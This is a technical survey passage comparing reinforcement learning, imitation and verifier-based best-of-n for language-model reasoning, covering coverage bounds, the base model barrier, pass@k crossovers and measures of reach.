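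### Tests on mathematics problems

The MATH experiments used the Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B instruct models. For imitation, Setlur and colleagues put a random number of wrong solutions before a correct one and trained the model to write the whole sequence. In one example, a farmer has 15 cows and three times as many chickens. The training text contains a wrong solution with 30 chickens, followed by a correct one with 45. At test time, the model revised its answer for as long as the budget allowed, and a majority vote over its attempts gave the final answer.

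The scorer-based method was best-of-*n*, which used a verifier to choose among independent samples. The researchers trained the verifier, which was the same size as the base model, to predict whether an answer was correct. With 16,384 training examples, best-of-*n* matched imitation using one eighth of the test-time tokens. With a budget of 4,096 tokens, it matched imitation using one sixth of the training data.

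These differences are large, but the comparison is narrower than the theorem. The imitation model learned to write wrong attempts before correct ones, so its training examples varied greatly in length by design. A model trained only on the correct solutions might have done better with small budgets. The budgets also include only the tokens the models write, not the verifier's computation.

Setlur and colleagues used best-of-*n* instead of reinforcement learning because training with long budgets was too expensive. They compare it to the first step of reinforcement learning. Their experiment therefore shows the benefit of a verifier at test time, but not whether training on the same scores would produce a better model.

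s1 is a 32-billion-parameter model trained to imitate reasoning written by a Gemini model. A technique called budget forcing makes it reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" to its text. On MATH500 and AIME, using a trained verifier to choose among many short answers gave better results than one long budget-forced attempt with the same number of tokens. The two methods differ in how they divide their tokens as well as in whether they use a verifier, so this comparison doesn't isolate the verifier's effect.

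### Where imitation did better

Imitation outperformed reinforcement learning when the base model's answers varied little in reward. When the researchers reduced this variation in the number task while keeping average performance about the same, imitation improved relative to the expert and overtook reinforcement learning.

A likely reason is that a narrow range of samples gives the reward predictor too little to learn from. The predictor was accurate on the base model's answers but not on the different ones produced during reinforcement learning, so training could exploit its mistakes. Setlur and colleagues suggest that anti-concentration may also have failed in these cases.

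In one experiment, MATH problems were sorted into three groups by how much the reward varied. With a budget of 1,024 tokens, imitation did better than best-of-*n* on the group with the least variation. It did worse on the group with the most, where the imitation-trained model mainly memorized its training answers. Most problems had fairly high variation, so best-of-*n* did better on average. But 1,024 tokens is enough for only two 512-token answers, which gives a verifier little to choose from. With a larger budget, best-of-*n* might also do better on the low-variation problems.

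### When the examples add something new

The theorem compares a scorer with an expert whose answers resemble the base model's, but examples from outside the model can teach it answers it rarely gives. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Sagtani and Garg, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,877 synthetic tasks that ask a model to diagnose failures in AI training runs. A program grades each answer and gives partial credit.

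| Training in the pilot | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.311 |
| 15 steps of GRPO | 0.314 |
| Imitation of 1,200 correct answers | 0.785 |

The pilot shows how quickly good examples can help when a model's own samples usually score poorly, but fifteen steps of reinforcement learning are too few to show that longer training would fail. If scores range from 0 to 1, a policy that averages 0.785 must be at a χ² distance of at least 1.05 from one that averages 0.311. This is more than twice the limit of 0.5 that Setlur and colleagues used on MATH.

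In the main experiment, Sagtani and Garg gave the model 60 steps of GRPO after imitation. Its score rose by 0.22 percentage points on familiar kinds of tasks, which could be chance, and by 0.33 points on unfamiliar ones. Most of the remaining errors were the same in every sample. GRPO can learn little from a prompt where every answer makes the same mistake, because no answer scores above the average.

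Imitating a stronger model can also damage abilities that the base model already has. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) compares reinforcement learning, using scores from a 20-billion-parameter verifier, with imitation of answers from a 120-billion-parameter model. Despite drawing on the larger model, imitation made the trained model worse at mathematics. The paper attributes this to forgetting, since training on one kind of material can overwrite skills learned earlier. This is a different problem from the one in the theorem, and more examples of the same kind would not necessarily reduce it.

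## Does reinforcement learning extend what a model can reach?

Reinforcement learning makes highly rewarded answers more probable, so the model first has to produce some. With GRPO, for example, the model learns almost nothing from a prompt when every answer in the sampled group is wrong. Zhou calculates that with groups of eight, this happens 43% of the time when the success probability *p* is 0.1, 92% of the time at 0.01 and 98% at 0.002.

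Training therefore depends on coverage, as best-of-*n* does. But all prompts share the same parameters, so training can also change the answers to problems the model never solved. A method learned on easier problems may raise the success probability on a harder one, but training may also make a rare approach that the harder problem needs even less likely. Whether the model can reach more after training depends on which effect is larger.

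### Coverage limits computation, not reward data

In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) count the rewards a developer has to collect during training separately from the answers the program has to sample. Rewards may require a human or a slow proof checker, while the program can sample answers without scoring them.

The analysis covers policies that multiply the base model's probability of each answer by *e* to the power of score/β and rescale the results. The score is a weighted sum of *d* known features of the answer, and β sets the penalty for moving away from the base model. *C* is the worst-case coverage coefficient of the best such policy.

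If the reward is a weighted sum of ten features, the exact rewards of ten well-chosen answers are enough to work out all ten weights, and so the reward of every other answer. The amount of reward data needed depends on the number of features, not on how rare good answers are. With *d* features, an existing algorithm called XPO needs on the order of *d*²/ε² rewards to come within ε of the best policy, whatever the coverage.

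However, knowing the features of a good answer is not enough to produce one. Foster and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm that gets its answers by sampling must draw on the order of *C* samples, even if it can sample from every policy in the family. With right-or-wrong rewards, a base model's success probability of one in a million and β = 0.05, the best policy is right 99.8% of the time and *C* is about a million.

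Online DPO, a simple method that collects rewards only for samples from the current model, can also need about *C* rewards. The researchers' own algorithm, SpannerSampling, avoids this by generating candidates with the base model and scoring only informative ones. Its computation still grows with *C*, as the lower bound requires.

### The base model barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu analyze policy gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO, under strong assumptions. They assume that training changes only the model's final linear layer, and that each prompt has exactly one correct answer, made of *N* tokens from a vocabulary of *k*. They also assume that some setting of the layer's weights scores every correct next token above all alternatives by at least a margin γ, provided the text so far is correct. In practice, developers usually train more than one layer, and most prompts have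 many correct answers.

Suppose the base model gives the correct answer a probability of at least α. A policy gradient method that receives only final rewards can then bring the error down to ε with about

(1/α + 1/ε)/γ²

reward queries, ignoring logarithms. The 1/α is the average number of draws needed to see one success. For the error over all prompts, the likelihood quantile Q(ε), which is the success probability that all but a share ε of prompts exceed, takes the place of α. If Q(ε) is close to zero, the method can fall back on random guessing, which takes about *k*ᴺ attempts. With *k* = 32 and *N* = 128, the values in one of their experiments, that is more than 10¹⁹².

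They call this the base model barrier and prove that no algorithm that uses only final rewards can do much better in the worst case. Better pretraining does not remove the barrier. With fewer than about 1/(γ²ε) labeled examples, any pretraining method can leave Q(ε) no higher than random guessing would. With substantially more examples, ordinary pretraining already reduces the error to about ε, so reinforcement learning has little left to add.

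The theorem concerns the hardest tasks that fit its assumptions. On those tasks, training on prompts the model can solve does not help enough with the rest. It may help more on real tasks, but the theorem does not establish how much.

### How step rewards avoid the barrier

A reward after every token changes what the base model has to provide. Each prompt's correct answer has a weakest token, the one to which the base model gives the lowest probability when all earlier tokens are correct. The token-level likelihood quantile at ε is the supremum of the values α for which at most a fraction ε of prompts have a weakest-token probability of α or less.

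In the multiplication example, the whole answer has probability 0.3, while its least likely token has probability 0.5. The difference grows with length. A correct answer of 128 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹.

With an exact checker for unfinished answers, training can use the same step-by-step redrawing as guided search. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that training then takes about

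(*N*/token-level quantile + 1/ε)/γ²

reward queries, again ignoring logarithms. Guessing a token at random takes about *k* attempts, so the first term never has to exceed *N* × *k*. With their values, that is 4,096 instead of 32¹²⁸. Unlike guided search, training keeps the result, so the model can later write the answer without a checker. Foster and colleagues reach a similar conclusion under additional assumptions.

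In Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's synthetic task, the base model almost never succeeded at four cluster centers. Training with final rewards left the success probability there near zero, even after 4,000 updates on 1,024 prompts each. Step rewards raised the average success probability at these centers, and the test error kept falling after it had leveled off with final rewards.

Few other tasks have an exact checker for every token. If the checker can only check longer steps, the relevant probability is that of generating a whole correct step, which may again be tiny. Partial credit for finished answers can help similarly, provided partial successes lead toward full ones. In the earlier unit-test example, training could make programs that pass four of the ten tests more common, but those programs may use an approach that can never pass the other six.

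### When the base model overtakes the trained one

The best-known evidence of a limit in practice comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each final answer. On mathematics benchmarks, the trained models had higher pass@1, but their base models overtook them once *k* reached the tens or hundreds, a reversal called the pass@*k* crossover. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine percentage points at *k* = 128. Programming and visual reasoning showed the same pattern.

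In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. On Minerva, training increased both the number of problems with accuracy near 100% and the number that the model never solved.

Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' lead. Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to the 25 GSM8K problems it solved less than 5% of the time and found valid reasoning for 24 of those problems. Raising the trained model's temperature until its answers were as varied as the base model's did not close the gap. By contrast, a model trained on the output of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every *k*, as expected if outside examples can add new methods.

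Wu and colleagues counted the correct answers each model found, with up to 8,192 samples per mathematics problem and 16,384 on some puzzles. ProRL v2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with unusually long training, had 2,388 correct answers in common with its base model. The base model alone found another 175, and ProRL v2 alone found another 48. Chance produces some differences in both directions, because a rare answer can turn up in one batch of samples and not in another, but it would not produce a 3.6-to-1 ratio in favor of the base model.

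### How training can lose rare solutions

If training averaged exactly over all possible answers, the usual objective would raise *p* on every problem where *p* is above zero. Zhou therefore attributes the losses to small samples. While a problem's sampled groups contain no correct answers, updates from other problems make the model more confident in its usual approach. The rare correct approach may become too unlikely to sample before training has reinforced it.

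Zhou's remedy, *Per-Problem Base Anchoring*, first samples eight answers to each training problem from the base model. If none is correct, it excludes that problem from the ordinary GRPO update and penalizes the model being trained for moving away from the base model's answers to it. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B on Omni-MATH problems, with each trained version's results averaged over three training runs.

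| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| GRPO | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| GRPO with anchoring | 29.0% | 73.0% |

At 256 samples, GRPO scored less than one percentage point below the base model overall. Zhou traces the drop to problems that the base model rarely solves in one attempt but usually solves given enough attempts. It is unclear how many of these problems were lost, because one table lists 654 of them and another lists only 201 lost problems of all kinds. The anchored model beat the base model at both the smallest and largest sample counts, so the base model does not inevitably overtake a trained model as samples increase. Zhou attributes the anchored model's gain to rare solutions that survived training, not to new ones.

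*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves that, in a model where prompts share a set of strategies, once those strategies specialize, every update that raises pass@1 lowers the success probability on some prompt. For example, suppose strategy A always solves the first nine of ten problems, strategy B always solves only the tenth, and the model uses the same mix of the two on every problem. If training raises A's share from 70% to 99.99%, pass@1 rises from 66% to 90%, but pass@256 falls from 100% to about 90%. A model that matched its strategy to each problem would avoid this loss.

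### Are the crossovers real?

Two pass@*k* curves can cross by chance, and the estimates at neighboring values of *k* come from the same samples, so they tend to be wrong together. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Chen Yang, 2026) therefore requires statistical evidence that the trained model is ahead at some *k* and behind at a larger one. Of nine public models tested at limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer, one met this standard, but only narrowly, and none did after a correction for testing nine models.

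The token limit strongly affected the results. Base models often write longer answers, so a tight limit cuts off more of them, and a cut-off answer usually counts as wrong. The table shows results for DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on the same 1,000 problems with up to 64 samples.

| Token limit | Base answers cut off | Trained answers cut off | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | None |
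| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | Visible, not statistically supported |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | Statistically supported |

Chen Yang then tested four models at the 32,000-token limit on 1,060 competition problems, drawing 128 answers per problem. DeepScaleR and a ProRL model, both with 1.5 billion parameters, fell behind their base model somewhere between about 11 and 63 draws. The other two models, with 7 billion parameters each, showed no statistically supported loss, though one could still appear with more draws. Wu and colleagues had used much larger samples to test one of these two, Skywork-OR1-7B, and counted 86 lost answers and 26 new ones.

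In a more controlled comparison, four versions of GRPO training all fell behind the same 1.5-billion-parameter base model at around 200 draws on 3,000 new problems, and stayed behind up to 4,096 draws. Supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead of the base model at every number of draws. The crossover is therefore real in some models, but many published examples are weaker evidence for it than their plots suggest.

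Results for individual problems do not fit the common explanation that training improves easy problems and damages hard ones. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts, but the ProRL model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. Among problems that the base model solved only once in 128 to 256 attempts, those that the trained models still solved typically became two to seven times easier. But 2% to 3% of the problems that the base model could solve fell to zero successes, and these account for the loss at large *k*.

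Average pass@1 can rise even when training makes a model much less likely to solve some problems. Suppose two problems both start at *p* = 0.01, and training raises one to 0.5 and lowers the other to 0.0001. Average pass@1 rises from 1% to 25%, while average pass@256 falls from 92% to 51%.

On the lost problems, over 99% of the trained models' attempts finished normally with an answer, usually the same wrong one. In most cases, the trained models still didn't reach the right answer even when they started from up to 4,096 tokens of the base model's correct reasoning. Drawing more samples from the trained models is therefore unlikely to solve these problems.

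### The case for gains beyond the base model

ProRL is the best-known attempt to show that longer training can extend a model's reach. Mingjie Liu and colleagues introduced it in 2025, using far more training steps than usual and taking measures to keep the model's answers varied. As Wu and colleagues recount, Liu and colleagues argue that base models outperform models trained with reinforcement learning at large *k* only in specialized domains where the base models were already well trained, and that reinforcement learning can add much more elsewhere. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for curriculum training, which presents problems in a planned order.

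Tests by Wu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on ProRL, partly support the argument. On a few puzzles, such as coloring graphs with 20 vertices, the trained model found solutions that the base model almost never found. Of the 48 answers that ProRL v2 gained, 39 were outside mathematics, but it also lost 113 there, including some on puzzles about family relationships and counting legs. Losses outnumbered gains by about three to one outside mathematics and seven to one within it.

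Dragoi and colleagues report much larger gains in Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves with probability at least τ. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on five kinds of mathematics problem from the OMEGA benchmark and tested it on problems that differed systematically from those in training.

| Model | Pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.3% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
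| GRPO | 17.9% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| KL-Cov | 28.3% | 33.6% | 23.3% |

KL-Cov, the best method, restrains updates on the tokens that would otherwise reduce the variety of answers fastest. It raised the share of problems solved at least 80% of the time from 1.1% to 23.3%. On the probability task, one of the five, the starting model still had the highest pass@*k* at large *k*. But it solved most of the problems it could solve there in only a small share of attempts, and its Cover@τ had already dropped sharply at τ = 0.025.

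Not every method helped. A version of GRPO with an extra reward for correct but improbable answers lowered Cover@0.8 from 39.7% to 34.0% on an integration task from another benchmark.

A gain in Cover@0.8 is a large practical improvement, but the starting model may already have been able to solve the newly covered problems. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each draw can find a correct answer in a few dozen draws, but Cover@0.8 counts only problems that the model solves at least 80% of the time.

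### Finishing, reliability and reach

In October 2026, Shan Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, proposed a way to separate these kinds of improvement. The paper compares 20 public models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to the models from which their reinforcement learning started. All the starting models could already reason at length before answering. It divides each change in pass@1 into three parts:

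- Finishing is the change from completing more or fewer answers within the token budget.
- Reliability is the change from being right more or less often once an answer is complete.
- Reach is the trained model's score on problems where the base model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, minus the base model's score on problems where the reverse happened.

Suppose a base model finishes 60% of its answers and gets 80% of those right, for a pass@1 of 48%. After training, it finishes 90% and gets 85% of those right, for a pass@1 of 76.5%. If none of the 28.5-point gain counts as reach, finishing more answers contributes 0.3 × 0.85, or 25.5 percentage points, and greater reliability on finished answers contributes 0.6 × 0.05, or 3 points.

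With budgets of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the changes. Much of this advantage disappears when the base models get more tokens. On the problems where finishing had helped most at 4,000 tokens, the trained models scored 68% and the base models 44%, but the base models scored 80% with 64,000 tokens.

The results differ at the token limits used in each model's training. For 16 of the 20 models, the base model already finished at least 93% of its physics answers within that limit. Reliability rose in all 16, by an average of 3.2 percentage points, while finishing more answers added only 0.2 points. Across all 20 models, the average gain in reach was 0.3 points, and no model gained more than 2.1 points on any of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems.

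A base model that gets a problem wrong eight times could still have a success probability as high as 31% on it, so a problem can seem to be newly within the trained model's reach by luck. Shan Yang checked 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem. In only five was the base model wrong in substance in every available sample. In one group of 121 cases, the base model solved 87 when given another 56 attempts.

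The measure can also miss real gains in reach. If the base model fails to finish even one of its eight answers to a problem, any gain on that problem is counted under finishing and reliability instead. Problems counted this way that the base model never got right accounted for about a tenth of the gain for most models and a third for those trained under tight token limits. The main set of physics problems also excluded those that a separate model with 8 billion parameters never solved, which limits how much reach could be measured. But on 671 physics problems without this filter, reach was still at most 1.8 points.

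A small training experiment in the same paper fits the theory that a model learns from the successes it samples. Repeated training on 60 hard physics problems raised the solve rate on those problems from 10% to 28%, but the solve rate on the other 293 hard problems did not change. Hints or worked solutions during training were not shown to help with new problems more than ordinary reinforcement learning did. The experiment ran for at most 60 updates, so longer training might transfer better to new problems.

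### What the two sides measure

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different parts of the distribution of success probabilities. The table shows how a change in *p* on one problem affects each measure.

| Change in *p* | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.9 | +85 points | Almost none | Newly counted |
| 0.01 to 0.0001 | −1 point | −90 points | None |
| 0.0001 to 0.01 | +1 point | +90 points | None |
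| 10⁻⁹ to 0.9 | +90 points | +100 points | Newly counted |

The OMEGA results show that reinforcement learning moved many problems into the range above 0.8, and the crossover results show that it left some others unsolvable in a few hundred draws. Both effects can occur in the same model. The higher reliability helps someone who draws one answer or whose scorer often makes mistakes. But the base model may be better for someone who can check answers exactly and draw hundreds of them, at least among the smaller models tested.

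Only the change in the last row, from practically unreachable to reliable, would show a real extension of reach. All three measures would record it, but Cover@0.8 and pass@1 cannot distinguish it from the first row without many samples from the base model. The graph-coloring puzzles suggest that large extensions do occur, but in mathematics and physics, the studies that compared the same problems before and after training found few.

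How far this holds for larger training runs is still disputed. Yue and colleagues left open whether more training could extend a model's reach beyond that of its base. Shan Yang found almost no relation between the number of training steps and reach, yet ProRL v2, one of the longest-trained models in the comparison, produced two of the five physics successes that held up. Four of the five models with at least 7 billion parameters had a reach of about one percentage point, more than any smaller model. Part of that difference arose because the automatic grader rejected some correct answers for their form, so it is unclear whether reach grows with model size.
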